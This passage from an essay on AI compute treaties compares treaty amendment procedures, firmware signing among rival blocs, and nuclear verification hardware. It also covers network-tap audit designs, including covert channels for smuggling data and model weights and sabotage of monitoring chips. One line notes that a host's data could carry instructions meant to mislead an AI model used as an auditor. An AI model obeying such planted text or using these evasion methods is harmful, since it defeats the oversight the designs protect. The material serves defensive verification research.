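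The Chemical Weapons Convention has a slow procedure for amending its main text and a faster one for administrative and technical changes to its annexes. Under the slow procedure, a single negative vote defeats an amendment. Under the faster one, the treaty's Executive Council examines the proposal and recommends whether to approve it. If the council recommends approval and no state objects within 90 days, the change passes. If a state objects, all the parties decide at their next conference, by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus. A change normally takes effect for all parties 180 days after the official notice of approval.

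The faster procedure covers every change to the list of controlled chemicals, but not changes to the section on challenge inspections (inspections that one state demands of another). The blocs could similarly use a quick procedure for changes to the counting code, but not for changes to the list of signers or the rules on what a device may reveal.

Even the faster procedure can be slow. The Conference of the States Parties' *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* began as a proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands on 16 October 2018, after the Novichok poisonings in Britain, and took effect in June 2020, almost 20 months later. The blocs' three-month firmware would have expired six times in that period.

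The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, allows "adjustments" to the timetable for phasing out chemicals on its list. Under Article 2, the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

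The 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment, and none of the six sets that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Under Article VIII of the 1974 version, most technical amendments instead count as accepted after a set period, normally two years, unless more than a third of the parties object or the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. An amendment that passes doesn't bind the states that objected.

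| Procedure | What would happen to the lower limit | Closest rule for devices |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention default | It binds Blocs A and B only | Each device requires its own bloc's signature |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, ordinary amendment | Bloc C's vote defeats it | All three blocs must sign |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical change | Bloc C objects, then loses the vote and is bound | No objection for 90 days, or else two of three signatures |
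| Montreal Protocol adjustment | It binds all three | Two of three signatures, a quota for each group, and a six-month delay |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | It passes, but Bloc C is exempt | Approval unless enough blocs object, with an exemption for objectors' devices |

The SOLAS rule would presumably count chips instead of ships, so Bloc C could defeat the amendment if it owned half the chips.

Tacit acceptance is harder for a device to check than signatures. If no objection reaches a device in an isolated data centre, nobody may have objected, or the host may have blocked the message. An official could sign a certificate stating that the period had passed without objection, but whoever held that key could ignore objections. A better method is to require blocs to record their objections in the public log. Each update would carry the full log, with witness signatures dated after the deadline,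 so the device could search for objections itself.

### Refusing an amendment

A government can usually refuse to follow an amendment it dislikes, even when a majority can legally bind it. Other states may protest or impose sanctions, but its own officials still control what happens on its territory. If devices accept two of three signatures, Bloc C loses that option. Its chips must install version 13 or stop working, and once updated, they will block any run above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever Bloc C's parliament has decided.

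The law also has ways to undo consent that a signature check lacks. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force, but a device accepts a valid digital signature even if the signer was threatened with force.

Many legislatures also have to approve treaty amendments, which can take years. The official who holds a bloc's signing key could put a new rule into effect before the legislature had debated it. Legislatures would probably have to authorise routine updates in advance and reserve their vote for larger changes.

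The draft superintelligence treaty lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months, roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that the remaining members could respond if a state outside the treaty suddenly began to catch up. Both periods are longer than the three months that a firmware version lasts. If devices are licensed individually, Blocs A and B could stop renewing Bloc C's licences as soon as it gave notice, and its chips would shut down while it was still a party with full rights.

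The draft's commentary suggests chips that need several countries' approval to keep running, so that the remaining members could disable the chips of a state that left. But Finke notes that a state is more likely to break an agreement that doesn't preserve enough of its sovereignty. The treaty should therefore say whether members have to keep signing during the notice period. Aarne and Petrie add that a state with its own chip factories could always leave gradually by making chips without guarantee processors, which would give the others time to react.

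### How draft AI treaties change their limits

Few AI treaty proposals explain in detail how their limits would change, and the proposals disagree widely about what the initial limit should be. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Four set an absolute limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the other four leave the number open.

The draft superintelligence treaty uses the strictest of these limits, 10^24, and has one of the most developed procedures for changing it. A technical body reviews new models and proposes changes to the limits. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, decides on them by consensus, so either country can veto a change. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

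A device could implement this procedure with an extra key that can sign only new values for the training limit, each valid for 30 days. If that official agreed with Blocs A and B, the lower limit would apply to Bloc C at once. If Bloc C refused to approve it, the old limit would return after 30 days. The article doesn't forbid the official from making the same change again on day 31, so a treaty that adopted this procedure should limit repeated changes.

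Full amendments take effect when the council agrees on them. Other parties can make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. A small state that joined would accept in advance whatever the United States and China later agreed on. The Vienna Convention permits this because its consent rule is only a default.

In a paper on how to loosen limits, Finke surveys arms control and environmental treaties and finds none that specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume, and envisages gradual increases in the training limit. A ratchet could implement those increases, but somebody would still have to decide when each one was due.

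A device can check the date, but not whether researchers have learned to control advanced AI. Finke considers a council of experts, which could give its approval through an additional required signature. The council might weigh the risks differently from the governments, and companies with money at stake would try to meet its conditions only formally. A fixed date is much easier to verify, but developers who expected the limit to rise then could stockpile chips in advance.

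### When the treaty and the code disagree

Programmers have to translate the treaty into code, and even a careful definition can be coded in two ways. The draft superintelligence treaty counts FLOP both as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations and as the actual number in whatever format the chip used, and it applies the higher figure. Programmers could take the higher figure for each operation or for the run as a whole.

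Suppose an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit operation, and a 32-bit operation counts as two. A developer trains a model with 6 × 10^23 8-bit operations and 3 × 10^23 32-bit operations.

- **For the whole run:** the 16-bit equivalent is 3 × 10^23 + 6 × 10^23 = 9 × 10^23. The actual number of operations is also 9 × 10^23, which is below the limit of 10^24.
- **For each operation:** every 8-bit operation counts as one and every 32-bit operation as two. The total is 6 × 10^23 + 6 × 10^23 = 1.2 × 10^24, which is above the limit.

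A programmer who chose between these readings would be deciding whether the run was legal, perhaps without noticing. The blocs could reduce this risk by attaching to the treaty a list of sample training runs, each with an agreed total. Engineers would test every new version on the list, and no bloc would sign code that gave a different total. Lawyers and programmers would have to write the list together.

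Some provisions can't be written as code. The draft allows exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but Petrie and colleagues point out that a device can't determine how people will use the results of a computation. An official would have to approve each exception and sign a permit for the device to check.

The treaty needs to specify whether its text or the code prevails if the two are found to conflict after the blocs have signed. If the code prevailed, its mistakes would become law, and any operation that version 12 failed to count would be legal. Investors in The DAO, a fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, had accepted terms that likewise put its code above any written description. In June 2016 someone used a flaw in the code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, and could claim to have followed the rules. Most of Ethereum's users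 adopted a software change that reversed the theft, while a minority kept the original record and split off.

When the written treaty and the code conflict, the treaty should prevail, but the device will enforce the code until somebody changes it. If the code is too lax, a host can still obey the treaty voluntarily, and the monitor can check the logs for violations. If the code is too strict, the device will block a lawful training run, and the owner can't fix it. Either correction needs the approvers' signatures, so if approval must be unanimous, a bloc that benefits from the mistake can prevent the correction.

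A court or panel could settle what the text means. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, a government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Executive Council can then judge whether there was a violation. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a ruling against itself. A stronger treaty would send disputes about code to a neutral panel and require every approver to sign a correction within a set time. The panel still couldn't make a bloc use its key. It could have its own key to replace one missing signature, but that would make it a powerful approver too.

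### Fears of abuse

Petrie and colleagues accept that whoever sets the rules could exert great power over how people use the devices, at very little cost. Aarne and Petrie would confine enforcement to specialised AI chips and keep it off personal phones and computers. They also suggest that states write limits on the use of enforcement into national laws or constitutions. They expect governments that come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons to impose some kind of control anyway, and they argue that shared devices could make that control more open and less intrusive.

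Critics of AI controls in general doubt that such powers would be used only for their original purpose. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in 2023 that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations still allowed to build them. In August 2025 David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, called kill switches in chips a gift to hackers and hostile actors. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in avoiding such requirements, but his warning also applies to firmware that expires, because anyone who could block its renewal could shut down a country's data centres.

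A veto protects Bloc C from Blocs A and B, but it doesn't protect citizens when all three agree. If every government wanted to stop people from running models that criticised governments, they could all sign a rule against it, and the devices would enforce it. Public source code would let people see what the rule did, but not remove it. The baseline ruleset is the only part of the scheme that would limit approvers who agreed, and Aarne and Petrie expect early devices to lack one.

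## Dividing hardware and firmware between rival parties

The procedures for signing and amending version 13 are all written for three blocs that run the same firmware on the same kind of device. The blocs could avoid some of the arguments if each relied only on equipment it had supplied itself. Since the late 1980s, nuclear weapons laboratories have been trying to build measuring equipment that two rivals can both accept, first with shared devices and more recently with divided ones.

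### Information barriers

Suppose two states agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. An inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. Measuring the gamma rays from the container could confirm this, but it would also reveal details of the warhead's design.

An information barrier is a measuring system that collects sensitive data, analyses it out of sight and displays only a simple answer, such as "pass" or "fail". *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two ways to get that answer. In the attribute approach, the system checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains at least a certain amount of plutonium. In the template approach, it compares the object's radiation with a stored measurement of a genuine warhead, perhaps one chosen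 at random and taken off a missile while inspectors watched.

*A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) reports that no treaty had used either approach by 2020. The only radiation detector in a nuclear weapons treaty was a simple neutron counter. It made a much less sensitive measurement, confirming under New START that objects declared to be non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

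### Trusted processors

Sandia built a computer for information barriers, known as a trusted processor. VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, evaluated it and then began to develop its own. Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, in *Trusted Processor*, explain the main choices in the Russian design:

- The processor outputs one bit, yes or no. It always waits a fixed time before displaying the answer, because a longer calculation could reveal something about the material.
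- There is no operating system, and programmers write everything in assembly language, in which each instruction corresponds to one machine instruction. The same source code therefore always gives the same binary, and inspectors can make what Brotz calls an exact comparison.
- The circuit boards have only two layers, so inspectors can follow every connection without X-rays.
- If anyone opens the case during a measurement, the processor erases its memory and cuts the power to the detectors.
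- The case blocks stray signals with shielding alone. A noise generator would hide them better, but an inspector would have good reason to distrust an extra transmitter.

The designers worried most about a "hidden switch", which would let a system pass every test with known samples and then give false results in real use. Kryukov and colleagues thought inspectors could find any such switch in fully documented software. They were less confident about chips, because nobody can quickly check the silicon against its documents. In the worst case, ordinary components could contain a "shadow processor" that waited for a signal and then changed the result. They suggested buying parts on the open market from several makers and shielding the case so that no signal could get in. But the detector still has to let radiation in, so a host might send the signal with a carefully arranged radioactive source.

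Sandia used its trusted processor in the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which takes the template approach. TRIS has two computers in one tamper-proof enclosure. The "red" computer handles the sensitive radiation data, compares it with the template, and passes only the result to the "black" computer, which communicates with the user. Polack and colleagues report that the same processor also worked in TRADS, a system that measures plutonium attributes, so inspectors could reuse much of their checking procedure.

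Separating red from black reduces the amount of equipment that can leak secrets, but one laboratory still designed both sides of TRIS. A foreign inspector would have to trust that laboratory or examine everything it built.

### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted information barrier. Hosts would have to allow the equipment near classified objects, and inspectors would have to be highly confident in the result, perhaps after examining it themselves. No system had met both requirements. The existing prototypes also relied on fairly complex hardware or software, even though their designers had tried to keep them simple.

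Their own prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, with a 6502 processor. Hobbyists have mapped all 4,237 of the 6502's transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions. The chip dates from the 1970s, so nobody could have planned a backdoor in it for an inspection system that did not yet exist.

The prototype records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection. It sorts them by energy into 12 bins and compares the counts with the template using a chi-squared test:

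χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the measured count in a bin and Tᵢ is the template's count. Suppose there are only two bins, with template counts of 100 and 400. A measurement of 110 and 390 scores 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, while one of 160 and 340 scores 36 + 9 = 45. If the parties have agreed on a limit of 10, the first object passes and the second fails.

In tests, the researchers measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and took another 150 measurements. The scores fell into two clearly separate groups. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough that an engineer could read it in a few days.

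An old design doesn't guarantee an old chip, because a host could put a modern circuit inside a 6502's packaging. Kütt and Glaser propose to check for this with X-ray microscopy or by confirming the age of the parts. The approach is also of little use in a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could send out about 40 gigabytes of data a second. To keep up, a 6502 running at one million clock cycles a second would have to process 40,000 bytes per cycle.

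### Who inspects the device last

Even a simple device presents a problem of timing. After the host has certified it, the monitor wants to examine it, and the host then wants to check that the monitor hasn't added anything. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that both parties will want the last private inspection. They propose random selection instead:

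1. The two parties design the system together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the measurement, and at least one more to take home and examine in any way it likes. The rest become spares under joint seal.
4. The parties test the chosen copy together, then use it.

Suppose the host certifies ten copies and secretly alters five. The chance that the monitor uses an altered copy and takes home a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the monitor could take home all nine others, the host would do best to alter only one copy, and its chance of success would fall to 10%. These figures assume that the monitor's laboratory recognises any altered copy it examines.

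Random selection protects against alterations to individual devices. If both parties have approved firmware with a hidden flaw, every copy has the same flaw, so it makes no difference which device the monitor picks.

### One party's hardware, the other party's firmware

A different approach lets each party supply the parts it worries about most. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, proposed modules that one party provides and the other can trust, even when they contain complex programmable parts. Polack and colleagues suggested a chain of simple modules in which data flows only one way. If the parties took turns supplying modules along the chain, each would control what went into and came out of the other's.

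Sandia then developed a reprogrammable information barrier based on an FPGA, which Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, chose because it has fewer unnecessary functions than a microprocessor. The following year, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, divided this kind of system between the parties:

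- The host supplies the hardware on the red side, where the sensitive data is.
- The inspecting party supplies the firmware that runs on that hardware.
- Each party brings its own black side, and the red side communicates with both.

The host's secrets stay inside a box the host built. The host can leave out radio transmitters, spare memory and any connection the agreement doesn't call for, and the inspector's firmware can't add them. The inspector wrote the program, so it knows which calculation the box is supposed to perform, and it reads the answer on its own equipment.

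Each party could still try to cheat with the parts it controls.

| Party | What it might try | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Build a red side that plays the firmware a recording of a genuine warhead | Joint tests with radioactive sources the host can't predict |
| Host | Add a hidden circuit that changes "fail" to "pass" | Random selection, and firmware that the host hasn't seen when it builds the hardware |
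| Inspector | Write firmware that gives a false answer when some secret value is high | Review of the source code by the host, and a limit on repeat measurements |
| Inspector | Hide data in the timing of the answer | A fixed delay built into the host's hardware |
| Either | Claim that its own black side showed a different answer | A comparison of the two displays before anyone leaves the room |

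The host's hidden circuit is probably the most serious threat. Its designer would have to guess how the inspector's firmware would configure the FPGA, which is difficult but perhaps possible if every version looks much like the last. The inspector could also have the firmware sign each result, but the signing key would be inside the host's hardware, where the host might be able to read it.

Dividing the hardware and firmware this way means the two parties no longer need a shared signing authority for firmware updates. If Bloc A monitored Bloc C with such a device, Bloc C would build the processor and Bloc A would write the counter. Bloc A could repair the counter at any time, but Bloc C would probably still insist on reading the new code. Three blocs that all monitored one another would need six such arrangements, one for each pairing of host and monitor.

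### Equipment shared with the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, sometimes shares measuring equipment with the operators of nuclear plants. Sharing saves money and reduces the staff's exposure to radiation. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, set out strict conditions:

- A deputy director general of the IAEA must approve each arrangement, after an analysis of how somebody could defeat the equipment.
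- The equipment stays under seal, and the operator can't get into it unless the IAEA is present.
- The IAEA approves and installs every upgrade and software patch.
- The operator declares how much material it has before it sees the measurements. Otherwise it could adjust the declaration to take advantage of measurement errors.

Operators often ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that the agency must treat its partner as a potential adversary with the resources of a state, a copy of the equipment to practise on, and full knowledge of the system except for its passwords and secret keys. Without proper safeguards, they add, the agency would not know whether anyone had tampered with its data.

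This is a single signing authority, and it can work because the IAEA isn't the operator's rival and the operator's government has already accepted its inspections. The three blocs have no comparable body for AI. The rule also means that the operator has to wait for the IAEA when sealed equipment breaks down. Such delays would be much more damaging in a data centre, where a broken guarantee processor could take an expensive AI chip out of service.

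### Duplicate guarantee processors

Aarne and Petrie consider a divided version of flexHEG for blocs that can't agree on one trusted chip. Each bloc designs and manufactures its own guarantee processor to a common specification, and everything passes through both. If their outputs don't match, the device locks down. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had the same backdoor. Countries outside the two blocs could also rely on the device if they believed the blocs weren't colluding.

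The extra processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price, which Aarne and Petrie think would be tolerable. But something has to compare the processors' outputs, and both blocs have to trust the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

Locking down on a mismatch lets each bloc shut down the other's AI chips. Bloc A could hide a trigger in its processor, then use it to produce a wrong answer and halt Bloc B's chips during a crisis. Petrie and Aarne mention a version with three processors that vote on what to do. Under a majority vote, the numbers are the same as for signatures.

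| Arrangement | Dishonest processors needed to pass a false report | Dishonest processors needed to halt the AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| One shared processor | 1 | 1 |
| Two that must match | 2 | 1 |
| Three that vote | 2 | 2 |

Duplicate processors protect against bad hardware but not bad firmware, because if both run the same binary and it miscounts, they will agree on the wrong total. The blocs could each write their own firmware, but the two programs would have to give identical answers in every case, down to the rounding. Suppose Bloc A installs the repaired counter on its processor and Bloc C keeps the old one. When work moves between chips, Bloc A's processor counts 1,050 operations, Bloc C's counts 1,000, and the device locks down. Bloc C can therefore still block version 13, even if no rule requires its signature.

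Aarne and Petrie also describe a crossed arrangement, in which Bloc A builds the enclosures for Bloc B's chips and vice versa. Each bloc has a strong incentive to build an enclosure that the other can't open. Aarne and Petrie don't think this would work for the guarantee processor, because Bloc A could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict Bloc B's chips.

### Separate computers joined by glass

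*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, goes further and describes a design with no chip that both sides have to trust. The design needs no changes to existing AI chips. The only parts that both sides must accept are simple optical ones, such as a splitter, which is two glass fibres fused so that light entering one comes out of both. An inspector can examine a splitter under a microscope, and it has no firmware to update.

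The system first collects evidence:

1. Devices called network taps sit on the cables between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the monitor.
2. A splitter gives the host a copy of everything the taps send. The host hashes its own record of the traffic and checks that the two sets of hashes match, so the taps can't slip secrets into the stream.
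3. A tap might still hide a message in the exact timing or colour of its light. The host therefore converts the signal to electricity and back into fresh light before it leaves the building. Another splitter shows the monitor's tap what the host sent on, so the host can't alter the hashes.
4. The host keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly.

Later, the monitor picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the original data behind them. The host enters this data into a sealed auditing room in its own data centre, where at least three small computer clusters receive identical copies. The host trusts one cluster, the monitor trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. Each cluster compares the data with the hashes, repeats the AI computation and checks whether it followed the rules. The result leaves the room only if all the clusters agree.

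Repeating an AI computation takes fast chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer give the fast chip the inputs but not the answer the host claimed, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

### What hashed traffic can still hide

Cankaya and colleagues propose a more detailed design for the first half of this system. Their gateway, at the edge of a data centre, hashes the traffic and rewrites the parts of each packet where a sender could hide a message.

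Some of those parts have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connection. If either the host or the monitor chose the random numbers alone, it could use them to carry messages, so the gateway gets them from a coin-flip protocol. In a toy version, the host picks 0110 and the monitor picks 1011. Each publishes a commitment to its number before either reveals one, so neither can react to the other's choice. The gateway then writes a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101. The result is random as long as at least one party chose at random.

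The researchers estimate what could still get through. AI models produce text in short pieces called tokens, and small rounding differences between machines can change which token comes next. An auditor who repeats the computation has to tolerate some of these differences, so a host could use them to hide about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

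That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte AI model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy and the host controls all the output, but it is far larger than the researchers' estimates for other leaks. Faking hardware failures, for example, would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

The remedy resembles a reproducible build. If the host records the model, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together, an auditor can repeat the computation and require the results to match bit for bit. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work that achieved this under fixed conditions.

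The hashes could also leak the host's secrets. If each packet contained a single token, the monitor could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and use the results to identify the token in each packet. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

Storing a year of traffic from 100,000 GPUs would take about 1,260 petabytes of hard drives. These would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The monitor needs to check only a small sample of the records. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is.

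Nobody has yet built or tested the complete gateway. Its designers expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. The gateway's security depends on the host having no other way to get data out, such as a hidden radio or signals on the power lines, so the system relies heavily on guards, sensors and inspections.

### Whether rivals should share a chip

Cankaya recommends that researchers strongly de-prioritise work on processors that two rival states could both trust. One reason is that three decades of work on nuclear verification produced nothing more complex than extremely minimal chips. Another is that researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon. This adds no circuits and doesn't alter the layout, so even an electron microscope is very unlikely to reveal it.

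Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic that governments could come to trust an open design by reviewing it together. They also propose watching the factories, testing every guarantee processor independently and taking detailed images of a random sample.

The nuclear record is weaker evidence than it appears because no treaty has yet called for inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead. No government has therefore had to choose between accepting an imperfect device for that purpose and losing an agreement it wanted. However, a guarantee processor is far more complex than anything the nuclear laboratories failed to agree on. The possibility of sabotage that alters a chip's trace chemicals is also a strong objection to relying on images of sample chips.

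Network taps and gateways record what happened, but they can't stop a training run inside the data centre. Blocking a forbidden computation before it starts requires controlling the chip itself, and firmware on or beside the chip is the most practical candidate for doing that. Taps also can't detect chips in a secret data centre, whereas a flexHEG chip smuggled into one would lock down when its firmware expired.

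The divided design looks better for an agreement that only verifies past use. The blocs could add it to existing data centres, and Cankaya wants deployment to take weeks or months, while Petrie and Aarne expect flexHEG hardware to take one to four years. An enforcement agreement would still need a shared chip or a pair of duplicates, but the blocs could start with taps while they develop the chip.

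### Signatures that a divided design still needs

The taps need very little maintenance. Cankaya wants their logic to be fixed and as simple as possible, with no software. If engineers build them from FPGAs, each side still has to authenticate the bitstream on the devices it relies on. The host and the monitor also have to agree on the hash function and the number of packets per hash, and make any changes at the same moment, or their hashes will stop matching.

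The computers in the auditing room have to run new programs as the rules change. Cankaya suggests that a small, simple computer should check that both the host and the monitor have signed a program before it is used. This 2-of-2 rule gives both sides the same vetoes as before. If Bloc A wrote an audit program that applied the lower limit on training runs, Bloc C could refuse to sign it.

Bloc C would also have good reason to read the program carefully, because an audit program has access to the host's models and customer data. It could be written to report a violation whenever a certain bit of the model was 1. The cross-check would catch this if Bloc C's cluster ran different software, but the monitor could infer the bit from the disagreement. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate before they investigate. A guilty host could also make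 its own cluster disagree, which would keep the verdict from leaving the room but start an investigation.

Some audits will need judgement, such as deciding whether a model's answers helped somebody run an influence campaign. Cankaya expects AI models to do some of this work. The parties would then have to approve the inspecting model as well as the code around it, and rebuilding the software would not show whether the model's judgement was fair. The host's data could also contain instructions meant to mislead the inspecting model.

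A delay in approving audit software does less damage than a delay in approving a guarantee processor's firmware, because the taps keep collecting hashes while the parties argue. A program they approve in June can still examine traffic from January. However, the parties need to set how long the host must keep its records, because a host that could delete them after six months would have a strong incentive to prolong the dispute past that point.
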